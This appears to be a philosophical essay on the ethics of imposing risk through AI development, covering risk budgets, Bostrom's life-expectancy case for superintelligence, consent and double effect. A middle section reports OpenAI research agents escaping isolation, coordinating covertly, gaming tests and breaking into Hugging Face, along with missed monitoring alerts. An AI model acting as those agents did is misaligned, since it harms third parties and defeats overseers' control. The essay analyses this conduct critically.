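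Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, replies with a story about a virus. City officials tell you that if you drive to the shop for new running shoes, your car will release a virus that is harmless to almost everyone. At any moment, exactly one person in the world is vulnerable to it, and it will spread around the world until it kills someone. Each person has only about a one in seven billion chance of being the victim, which is too small for any of them to object to. But if you drive, you will almost certainly kill someone for a pair of shoes. Tenenbaum thinks you plainly may not drive, and this seems right, because you know there will be a victim even though you can't know in advance who it will be.

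The appeal to individual complaints would not help an AI developer even without this objection. The skiers are two different people, so neither bears the combined risk, but successive AI models endanger the same people each time. If each release has an independent 2 percent chance of killing you, you are more likely than not to be dead by the thirty-fifth, and you can complain about that on the basis of your own risk alone.

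Tenenbaum prefers a rule without percentages. He thinks moral rules apply to what people do knowingly. You may shoot a skier if you know that he means to kill, but not otherwise. If you know this about two skiers, you may shoot both, because the rule sets no limit on the combined risk of the two shootings.

How much evidence someone needs in order to know something may depend on how much is at stake. Tenenbaum imagines charging children $20 to pet a llama that he knows does not spit. Then he hears that the next child is allergic to llama saliva, and that one spit would leave her in agonising pain for life. He has learned nothing new about the llama, but he no longer seems to know that it won't spit, and he should turn the child away. By that standard, OpenAI would have needed extremely good evidence to know that GPT-5 was safe.

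However, the problem of total risk returns when we consider a series of acts together. A soldier may know, each time he fires, that his target is an enemy fighter. He may also know that in a long enough war he will eventually make a mistake. Should he judge each shot separately or all his shots in the war together? Tenenbaum answers that a series of acts is itself something a person does, and that it can be wrong even if each act in it would have been permissible alone.

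In his best example, a man brings his dog to work in a large office building where one colleague is allergic to dogs, though he doesn't know which one. She would have a reaction only if she got stuck with the dog in a broken lift, which is so unlikely that he may occasionally ride the lift with it. Then the company makes him the lift operator, and he rides with the dog all day. Each ride is no more dangerous than before, but if his colleague falls ill, he can no longer call it a tragic coincidence. He should leave the dog at home, though he may still bring it in once in a while.

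This also explains why nobody can make a murder acceptable by dividing it into smaller risks. If you fire six revolvers at Mary, each with one bullet in its six chambers, you have about a two in three chance of killing her, about the same as firing one revolver with four bullets.

Tenenbaum can't say which ride with the dog is one too many, which is the weakness of his view. He accepts this because he thinks the line between a trivial risk and serious endangerment is vague anyway. He adds that when a series of acts is wrong, each act in it is sometimes wrong too, if there would be no point in doing the act only once. A soldier's shot is an example, since hardly anybody goes to war intending to fire just one. AI companies are more like the soldier than the man with the dog, because they raise money and build data centres expecting each model to lead to a better one.

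So the individualist defence may still work for courts, but it fails for the virus and doesn't help developers. Tenenbaum's account still works, but the line it draws is vague. Someone who wants numbers could apply the limit to total risk, so that after you take a 4 percent risk, only about 1 percent of a 5 percent limit remains. This is a strange rule for the skiers, because ten people on one mountain would die because a rescue on another had used up most of the limit. It is much less strange for a company that keeps exposing the same people to the same kind of danger.

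### One release, one company or the whole industry?

A risk budget has to be assigned to someone. Suppose the limit is 2 percent and five companies will each release ten models. If the risks are independent, they add up as follows.

| Risk of each release | One release | One company's ten releases | All fifty releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
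| 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| 3% | 3% | 26.3% | 78.2% |

Whether releases break the limit can depend on whether we count the risk from a single release, from all of a company's releases, or from the whole industry's. If each release carries a 0.01 percent risk, all three are within the limit. At 0.1 percent, each company's total is within the limit, but the industry's total exceeds it. At 0.3 percent, every company's total exceeds the limit, though no single release does. At 3 percent, even a single release exceeds it.

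Counting risk by release is the most convenient method for developers and the easiest to abuse. A company could split one big improvement into ten small updates, each with its own risk allowance. The method would also miss any danger that arises before release, as when agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face. And it would let even a very pessimistic developer continue. If a developer thinks AI has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and spreads that risk evenly over fifty releases, each release carries just under 0.6 percent, so a limit of 2 percent per release would permit all fifty.

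It makes more sense to count the risk from a company's whole programme. Duties belong to agents, and the people who run a company plan its models as a series, so they are in the position of the man who has taken the job in the lift. But if each company has its own limit, the total permitted risk grows whenever somebody founds another one. Häggström recalls that DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI. If each of the four may take a 2 percent risk, the total is nearly 8 percent.

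The people in danger care about the industry's total risk, since it makes no difference to them whose model kills them. The industry isn't an agent and can't have a duty to stop, but the companies in it can. Suppose five chemical plants discharge waste into one river, and no regulator has set each plant's share of what the river can safely carry. The manager of the fifth plant knows roughly how much the others release. If the water is already close to poisoning the town downstream, she can't defend her own discharge by saying that it would be harmless in a clean river.

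## Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery: consent and rights against risk

In a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that not building advanced AI is also dangerous, whereas the risk limits discussed so far treat it as safe. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. Superintelligence might bring about that change by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

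Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The patient can expect to live only a few more months without the operation. She may die during surgery, but if she survives she gains many years in better health. She could sensibly accept quite a high risk, and Bostrom thinks the same is true of people facing death from old age.

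### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes the average person has 40 years left, roughly the gap between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of just over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average, because 1 divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

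(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. At a 97 percent risk, a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years. At a 10 percent risk, the average is 1,260 years.

Bostrom's 97 percent figure is only the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising. He does not conclude that anyone should take that risk, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this infuriating because Bostrom built much of his reputation on the importance of future generations. He thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for choosing which calculation to publish first.

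The developer must also choose when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Bostrom's formula then puts the best launch time a little over nine years from now, when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Waiting another year would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, most of whom would have lived to benefit from the earlier launch. A developer who aims only to maximise life expectancy could therefore choose to launch with an almost one in five chance of killing everyone, more than nine times the risk Aaronson would accept.

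In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is often best to pause at a particular moment. He expects safety research to go fastest once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries.

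### One operation, many patients

People have different numbers of years left, and this matters more when the benefit is small. Suppose AI cures some diseases without stopping ageing, and so adds only 20 years to each life. Someone with L years left gains on average when

(1 − x) × (L + 20) > L, or x < 20 / (L + 20)

The table compares this with Bostrom's original assumption.

| Years left without AI | Highest risk worth taking for 20 extra years | Highest risk worth taking for a 1,400-year life |
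|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 99.4% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% |
| 60 | 25% | 96% |

Suppose a launch carries a 50 percent risk of death but gives survivors 20 extra years. It would raise the remaining life expectancy of a woman with 8 years left to 14 years, but lower that of her granddaughter, who has 60 years left, to 40. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that anyone who gives priority to the worst off therefore has an extra reason to hurry.

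People also disagree about how much risk a longer life is worth. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, so he counts each extra year as worth a little less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics. In the simple model, that rate lowers the break-even risk only from 97 to about 93 percent. But someone could refuse the coin flip for any number of extra years without being confused about her own interests, and the highest risk she would accept from AI would then be below 50 percent, however long a life it could give her.

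It is hard to make such choices for somebody else. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them consistently underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. An AI company is unlikely to judge the preferences of eight billion strangers more accurately.

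### Who chooses the operation?

The main deontological objection to Bostrom's comparison is that a heart patient decides about her own operation, while a developer who launches superintelligence decides for everyone. If a surgeon operated on a competent patient after she had refused, he would wrong her even if the odds were excellent and the operation worked. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

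A developer might reply that people would agree if they understood what was on offer. Doctors rely on this kind of hypothetical consent when a patient arrives unconscious, because they can't ask her and she would presumably want them to operate. If she wakes up and refuses further treatment, they can no longer presume her consent. Developers can ask most of the people they endanger, so they have much less justification for presuming consent.

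They might also guess wrong about what risk people would accept. Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts she would accept even 1 percent. He has no survey to support this, but he is right that her life expectancy doesn't determine her answer. She may care more about her children, or about people not yet born, than about living for centuries. A developer who overrides her answer for her own good is acting paternalistically. Häggström doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects it at these odds.

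Kant's humanity formula leads to a stricter test. In the 1980s, Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard both read it as requiring that the people affected by an act could possibly consent to it. To consent, a person must know what is happening and have a real chance to refuse. A lender can't consent to a false promise of repayment, because the trick works only if he doesn't know about it. A robbery victim knows what is happening but can't consent either, because refusing wouldn't stop the robbery.

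A developer who is honest about the danger meets the first half of this test but not the second, because refusing to use a chatbot doesn't let anyone escape the risks of superintelligence. People also can't refuse the small risk that an airliner will crash into their homes, yet few of us think that airlines treat everyone on the ground merely as a means. The test therefore can't require that people be able to refuse every risk, and we still need to know which risks they must be able to refuse.

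### Do people have a right not to be put at risk?

Philosophers have tried to answer this by asking what rights people have against risk. Judith Jarvis Thomson asked in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) whether a right not to be harmed implies a right not to be put at risk of harm, and was reluctant to say that it always does. If it did, a man who lit his gas stove would infringe the rights of everyone in the building, because stoves occasionally explode. David McCarthy defended a right against risk in 1997. The stove example is a weaker objection if other considerations can outweigh the right, since the man may then light the stove but still owes his neighbours some care.

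In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argues that a risk takes away safe options even from people it never harms. Suppose somebody buries a landmine in a field that you cross every day, and by luck you never step on it. You are unhurt, but you can no longer cross the field safely, and somebody else made that choice for you. You could walk around the field if you knew about the mine. A risk of extinction is worse in this respect because nobody can avoid it.

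This explains how a developer could wrong people even if its launch went well. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) make a similar point about a reckless driver, who may wrong others without hitting anyone. They also distinguish between those who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those who face it. The heart patient belongs to all three groups, and so do AI executives. Most other people face the risk and may benefit, but have no say in the decision. Douglas and colleagues argue that this dependence can become domination, in which some people are at the mercy of others' decisions.

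Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. He argues that others may override this right if the risk belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Road traffic, where the risks are roughly mutual, can meet this condition, because even people who never drive rely on ambulances and food deliveries.

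The AI race has a much weaker claim to be such a system. The exchange must benefit each person at risk, so a higher average life expectancy is not enough. The granddaughter in the earlier example loses 20 years on average, however much her grandmother gains. The system must also be fair, but AI executives impose a risk on a farmer in Chad who imposes no comparable risk on them. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading country's citizens and the people who launch AGI might gain more than others, but leaves this outside the scope of his paper. To meet Hansson's condition, a developer would have to guarantee poor people abroad a share of any new medicine, and would still owe them an explanation of why the risk was worth taking.

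### An experiment without volunteers

In *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, Yampolskiy (2013) argues that AGI research belongs in the same category as human cloning and certain medical experiments, which governments ban or restrict because they might harm their subjects. He proposes that boards of AI experts review each research proposal, as medical boards do. The boards would allow systems built for limited jobs such as sorting mail, but could defund or ban work that might lead to uncontrolled AGI. Safety research could be exempt. Yampolskiy also objects that an AGI might be conscious and suffer in experiments.

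His argument about harm becomes stronger when consent is also considered. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* describes the common view that researchers may not sacrifice their subjects for the public good because, as Kant taught, people are ends in themselves. The theologian Hans Jonas feared that any experiment on human beings might treat a person as a "thing". Researchers reduce that danger by explaining the risks to volunteers and letting them leave. A developer experimenting on the whole world could not let anyone leave. Even eager participants might be unable to give informed consent, because the developer could not tell them what the system would do.

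Consent might not be enough either. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment, and many bioethicists opposed such trials for Covid-19. Quigley (2024) reviews their objections in *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?* and concludes that the crucial question is how much harm researchers may expose people to. It is hard to imagine a review board approving a trial with a 10 percent chance of killing each healthy volunteer, even if they had all consented.

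Healthy volunteers usually take risks so that researchers can help other people, whereas superintelligence might save the lives of the people it endangers. As Bostrom says, this makes developing it more like a treatment than an experiment, and doctors may offer a dying patient an operation they would never consider for a healthy one. If developing superintelligence really is in everybody's interest, perhaps the developer does not need everybody's consent.

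### When a risk is in everyone's interest

The best defence of that idea comes from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. Contractualists refuse to add up small complaints until they outweigh a large one. They would save one person from death rather than any number of people from headaches, so nobody can accuse them of sacrificing individuals for a greater total benefit.

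Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, applies this to risk by looking at each person's prospects before the act, which philosophers call the ex ante view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of recovering completely and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The riskier vaccine is then worth 9.99 to each child on average.

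Someone who cared only about Ann, one of these children, would choose the riskier vaccine for her. The same reasoning applies to every other child, so Frick would give them all that vaccine, although about 1,000 of them will probably die. Afterwards the government can tell each family: "When we had to choose, we did what was in your own best interest."

The rival ex post view is based on the complaints people will have once the results are known. Some child will almost certainly die from the riskier vaccine, and her complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg, so this view favours the safer vaccine. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists. They have trouble justifying the risks that most public policies create if they judge by outcomes, but if they judge by prospects, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit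 analysis.

On Frick's view, a developer could justify a launch without anyone's consent if it improved each person's prospects more than any alternative would. If a launch offered long enough lives, it could easily be better for everyone than never launching, but waiting is also an alternative. Suppose launching now carries a 20 percent risk and launching in ten years carries a 2 percent risk. If we keep Bostrom's 1,400 years and his assumption of a constant yearly death rate, the grandmother with 8 years left can expect 1,120 years from an immediate launch and about 400 if she has to wait. Her granddaughter can also expect 1,120 years from an immediate launch, but about 1,170 if they wait, so no date is best for both of them.

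When interests conflict, Frick compares the strongest complaints on each side. The grandmother stands to lose about 720 years if the launch is delayed, while her granddaughter stands to lose only about 50 if it goes ahead now. The ex ante view therefore seems to favour launching now, so contractualism may not protect the young from the AI race. A deontologist could reply that the grandmother's complaint is about not being rescued, while her granddaughter's is about being endangered. Whether that difference matters is the main question raised by Andreessen's claim that delaying AI is murder.

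Children in a vaccination programme also differ from most people facing AI because they are too young to decide. An adult heart patient may refuse an operation that is plainly in her interest, and the surgeon must accept her refusal, so her interest alone does not justify operating. Frick's argument is more persuasive when nobody can opt out individually, as with a superintelligence that changes the whole world. But people's answers still matter in that case, because a developer can consult them as a group.

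*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why we owe compensation to people injured by useful but risky practices. If the practice was in a victim's interest beforehand, she seems to have no complaint when it injures her. Most of us think she does have one, which suggests that she keeps her right against being harmed even when the risk was in her interest.

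### Killing 97 percent to extend the lives of 3 percent

A machine that killed 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years would raise each person's expected remaining life from 40 years to 42. In Bostrom's simple model this is equivalent to a 97 percent chance of extinction, and he says in a footnote that x, the probability of extinction, can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. But switching on the machine would be certain to kill about 7.8 billion people so that 240 million could live for centuries, and nearly everyone would call that mass murder.

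The ex ante view has trouble explaining why. Rüger shows the problem with a smaller case. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, their heavy glass will stop the bullets, but splinters will permanently scar the people inside. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary glass box, contractualism requires you to spare her, because the scars of 25 people don't together outweigh one person's death.

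Suppose the boxes are opaque, so that nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage then has a 1 in 26 chance of being in it. If a scarred life is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Shooting at the weak box is in everyone's interest beforehand, so on the ex ante view you should let the hostage in it die. Rüger sees no reason why it should matter that the boxes are opaque.

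Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to save the ex ante view by asking whether the victim's fate is already settled. He discusses a case in which a cloud of dust will kill whichever Californian has a certain genetic weakness, though nobody knows who that is. The only alternative is for a man in Florida to lose his leg. Steuwer thinks the vulnerable Californian can object to certain death, even though she doesn't know she is the one in danger. But if a truly random roulette wheel in the sky will pick the victim after the decision, no Californian faces more than a one in 40 million chance of death, and he thinks the government may expose Californians to that risk.

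Steuwer's view would condemn the machine if it killed everyone with a particular gene, since those people would already be doomed. But if the machine used a truly random wheel, each person would have only a chance of dying and better prospects overall, so the view would apparently allow it. It is hard to believe that choosing the victims more randomly could make it permissible to kill 7.8 billion people.

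Rüger reports that Frick would sometimes limit his own theory. In one case, a mine's owners can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on safety and prevent about 20 later deaths among 1,000 others. On the ex ante view, they should rescue the trapped miner, because each of the others faces only a small extra risk. Frick thinks this goes too far, and corrects the result by appealing to a concern for people's well-being in general. If we measured well-being in years of life, that correction would not rule out the machine, because the machine raises the total. Rüger makes the same objection about the glass boxes, where sparing 25 people from scars also produces the greater total.

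But the machine differs morally from the AI launch, because it is certain to kill billions of people for the benefit of the survivors. In Bostrom's gamble, either everyone dies or everyone benefits, so nobody dies for someone else's benefit. Nozick's point about the separateness of persons therefore has less force against the gamble. The comparison with surgery is attractive for the same reason, since the patient who bears the risk is also the one who stands to gain.

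Even so, a shared fate does not make the launch harmless. On average it kills as many people as the machine does, and if it fails, it kills everyone. The machine example shows that an act can improve everyone's prospects and still be monstrous, so a developer can't justify a launch by life expectancy alone.

The difference between the two cases is clearer at a lower risk. Suppose the machine killed only 1 percent of people, about 80 million, and gave everyone else 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 1,386, but a deontologist would still object to killing 80 million people. Many of us would accept an operation with the same risk and reward. Whether a developer could impose that risk on everyone depends on how much risk is permissible and on who agreed to it, and neither can be determined from the arithmetic alone.

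### From a personal veto to a public vote

If informed consent worked as it does in medicine, everyone would have to agree before a developer launched superintelligence, so one objector among eight billion people could block it. Häggström takes up Hansson's 2006 objection that almost no large project could go ahead if everyone had a veto. But Hansson also thinks that a weaker requirement shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström therefore concludes that the medical rule isn't well suited to engineering projects that affect whole societies.

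The veto problem is a good reason not to require unanimity for every bridge and power line, but a weaker reason to ignore refusal when the danger is grave. A town can build a bridge over one resident's objection because it can keep the risk to her very low and she can use the bridge too. If 20 of the 30 passengers on a bus vote to drive across a bridge that has a one in ten chance of collapsing, the other ten should at least be able to get off first. Nobody can opt out of the risk from superintelligence, so the people who refuse it have a stronger complaint than they would on the bus.

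Häggström proposes collective consent instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

A majority can't consent on behalf of everyone else the way a patient consents for herself. If 60 percent of people voted to kill the other 40 percent, the vote would not make the killing permissible. A vote to launch superintelligence is less sinister, since the majority would risk their own lives too, but they might still be gambling with other people's interests. Older voters could favour an early launch that was a bad bet for the young, and children, who have the most years to lose, could not vote. If the launch killed everyone, the losing side could not reverse the decision at the next election.

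A fair vote would still partly answer the complaint about domination, because it would give the people who face the risk a share in the decision. It could also settle disagreements that the theory of rights leaves open, such as whether to accept a one in a million risk or insist on one in a billion. But people who voted no would still not have chosen to take a 10 percent chance of being killed.

Opinion polls are further from consent than elections, because someone who answers a pollster doesn't authorise anything and may have thought about superintelligence for less than a minute. The questions "Should companies build AI that could cure most diseases?" and "Should companies build AI that might kill everyone?" could describe the same launch and get very different answers. To learn whether people accept Bostrom's bargain, pollsters would have to state the risk and the likely benefit, and offer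 the choice of waiting for a safer system. They would also need to report the answers by age and country, because a majority in one group can't speak for people in another.

A careful poll could nevertheless test a developer's claim to hypothetical consent, because the claim that people would accept the risk if they understood it is a prediction. If the developer explained the risk and most people refused, the developer would have to give up that defence, even if it could still show that a launch would raise their life expectancy.

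## OpenAI's training after the July 2026 breach: harm foreseen but not intended

A developer that exposes people to a risk without their consent can still say that it means them no harm. Many deontologists would count this in its favour, because they think it is worse to harm someone on purpose than to cause the same harm as a side effect. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 raises the question of how much that distinction can excuse. Its agents did damage that nobody at the company wanted, and the company then had to decide whether to keep training more capable ones.

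### From the breach to the end of 2026

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. They worked as agents, carrying out tasks on their own, and OpenAI meant many of them to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions. One left a note for others on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. A team at the company noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents overloaded a shared service and the security team rebuilt it, but the people leading the rebuild did not realise the agents had been using the service to exchange messages. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests.

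The tests measured how well the models could break into software. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and agents stuck on these searched other companies' systems for answers. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also hacked four services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and on 21 July the company announced that its agents were responsible.

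Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the board. They found a way to cheat on the tests within four hours and spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that excluded the warning signs of May and June.

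Straight after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. On 18 August, it announced a broader pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

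On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. About a week later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that the update was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

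OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Five days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that his proposal did not commit the company to stop. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

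### The doctrine of double effect

Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life. Catholic philosophers developed this into the doctrine of double effect, which sets four conditions for doing something that a person knows will also cause serious harm. The act must be permissible apart from the harm. The person must not intend the harm. The harm must not be his means of achieving the good he seeks. The good must be important enough to justify the harm.

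The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the doctrine as combining a special permission to cause death incidentally with a general prohibition on causing it as a means. In traditional Catholic versions the prohibition is absolute. An absolutist needs the permission because shells and bombs nearly always kill bystanders, so without it the duty not to kill would rule out almost any war, even a defensive one.

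Philosophers usually explain the doctrine with two bomber pilots. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces the pair to Elizabeth Anscombe's discussion of terror bombing in the Second World War, through Jonathan Bennett and Michael Bratman. Both pilots know that they will kill 50 civilians, and both hope to shorten a just war. The first bombs a weapons factory, and the civilians die because they live next door. The second bombs the civilians' homes because he expects their deaths to frighten the enemy into surrendering. If all 50 happened to be away that night, the first pilot would still have destroyed the factory and would be relieved, but the second would have failed and would have to try again. Under the doctrine, the first may drop his bombs if the factory matters enough, but the second may not.

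### Did OpenAI intend the harm, or need it?

OpenAI did not intend the attack on Hugging Face. It wanted the agents to solve the tasks inside the test environment, and it would have learned more about their skills if they had. The agents attacked deliberately, to the extent that software can. One of them wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued, while some others refused to take part. OpenAI had also unknowingly rewarded similar conduct. When it reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that elaborate cheating had become more common and that the training had reinforced it.

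But rewarding something unwittingly is different from intending it. If a company pays its salespeople for each contract and some of them bribe customers, the directors did not intend the bribery. They are much more to blame if they find out and leave the bonuses unchanged. OpenAI says it is changing its training to also reward a model for recognising an impossible task and stopping.

OpenAI also does not seem to intend the larger danger, human extinction, since its stated mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. A developer who wanted AI to replace humanity would intend extinction, or at least accept it as part of the plan.

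The harm was also not a means to anything OpenAI wanted. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI has since called it a "warning shot" and learned a good deal from it, but it did not run the tests to cause an accident it could learn from. If a company released agents onto other people's networks to see what they would do, the danger to those people would be part of its method, and the doctrine would forbid it however useful the results were.

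### Was the training permissible in itself?

Whether training is permissible in itself depends on how we describe it. If we describe it as running calculations on a company's own computers, it sounds as innocent as driving to work. But OpenAI was also running agents that were good at breaking into software, without the protections it gives its public products. It left some of those protections off because it wanted to measure everything the models could do before deciding what safeguards they would need.

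That reason does not justify the lack of monitoring, because an automated monitor can read an agent's reasoning and alert the staff without making the agent less capable. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

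The doctrine also applies only to harm that a person foresees, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's leaders foresaw this. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the agents' behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Some staff knew that agents had reached the internet, but the people who restarted the tests apparently did not understand what this meant. The leaders can plead ignorance, but that is a separate defence from double effect, and it is weak when the company already had the information. OpenAI itself concluded that the incident "should never have occurred".

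Since 21 July 2026, nobody at OpenAI has been able to claim they didn't know about the danger. That month OpenAI also described another model that often kept looking for ways to act outside its test environment, where previous models would have stopped and returned to the user. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed break-ins by their own models between July and September. If OpenAI's agents attack another company now, OpenAI's leaders will have foreseen the danger, though perhaps not how the attack would happen.

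Training after the breach is easier to defend because OpenAI takes more care than it did in July. It isolates its agents more strictly and requires monitoring whenever models as capable as those involved in the breach use tools in training or tests. But the training is also harder to defend, because OpenAI now runs the remaining risk knowingly. If people have a right not to face even a small chance of death without their consent, the training violates that right however careful the company is. The doctrine of double effect can't settle whether they have such a right, because it assumes we already know which acts are permissible in themselves.

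### Weighing a chance of extinction

Proportionality is fairly easy to judge for the harm the agents actually did. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers, and the agents obtained limited private data. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). These are serious wrongs, but a company can estimate the damage and compensate the victims. Learning what a model can do before releasing it might well justify some risk of a break-in, but hardly a risk that routine monitoring would have reduced.

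Proportionality is much harder to judge when the harm is a chance of killing everyone. The pilot who bombs the factory both destroys it and kills the civilians, so he can weigh one result against the other. In Bostrom's gamble on superintelligence, either the good or the harm would come about, but not both, so a developer has to weigh the chance of one against the chance of the other.

The developer must also decide what to compare with training now. OpenAI could have chosen never to train the model, or it could have extended its August pause and trained the same model later with better safeguards. Compared with a longer pause, the only benefit of training now is avoiding what people would lose by waiting. In a hypothetical case, a three-month delay leads to 50,000 deaths that the model would have prevented, but gives researchers time to halve the chance that it kills all eight billion people.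 If that chance starts at one in 10,000, halving it prevents 400,000 deaths on average, so the company should wait. If it starts at one in a million, halving it prevents only 4,000 deaths on average, far fewer than the 50,000 that result from waiting. A deontologist who thinks killing is worse than failing to save would wait at lower levels of risk too, but she would still need to know roughly how large the initial risk is. No test that OpenAI has described could distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

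The doctrine of double effect still applies when developers are uncertain about the risk of extinction. It requires anyone who causes harm to have a proportionate reason, so the uncertainty counts against them. A pilot who doesn't know whether ten people or ten thousand live beside a factory must find out before bombing it, or choose another target.

A developer could reply that, unlike the pilot, who can send a plane to photograph the town, it has no way to learn how a new model behaves without training it. This is partly true, and it helps explain why OpenAI held back its largest run in August and used smaller ones to study how its models behaved. Smaller runs can provide some advance information, as the photographs would, but a larger model may behave differently, as the agents did in July when they kept going where earlier models would have given up.

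### Walzer's amendment

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that the traditional conditions are too easy to meet. The pilot who bombs the factory can truthfully say he doesn't want the civilians to die and still do nothing to spare them. Walzer thought the pilot must also try to reduce the harm he foresees, even at risk to himself. He praised Free French pilots who bombed targets in occupied France from a low height, which spared more French civilians but gave German gunners a better chance of shooting the pilots down. Walzer thought soldiers could stop adding to their own risk at about the point where more of it would almost certainly ruin the mission or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

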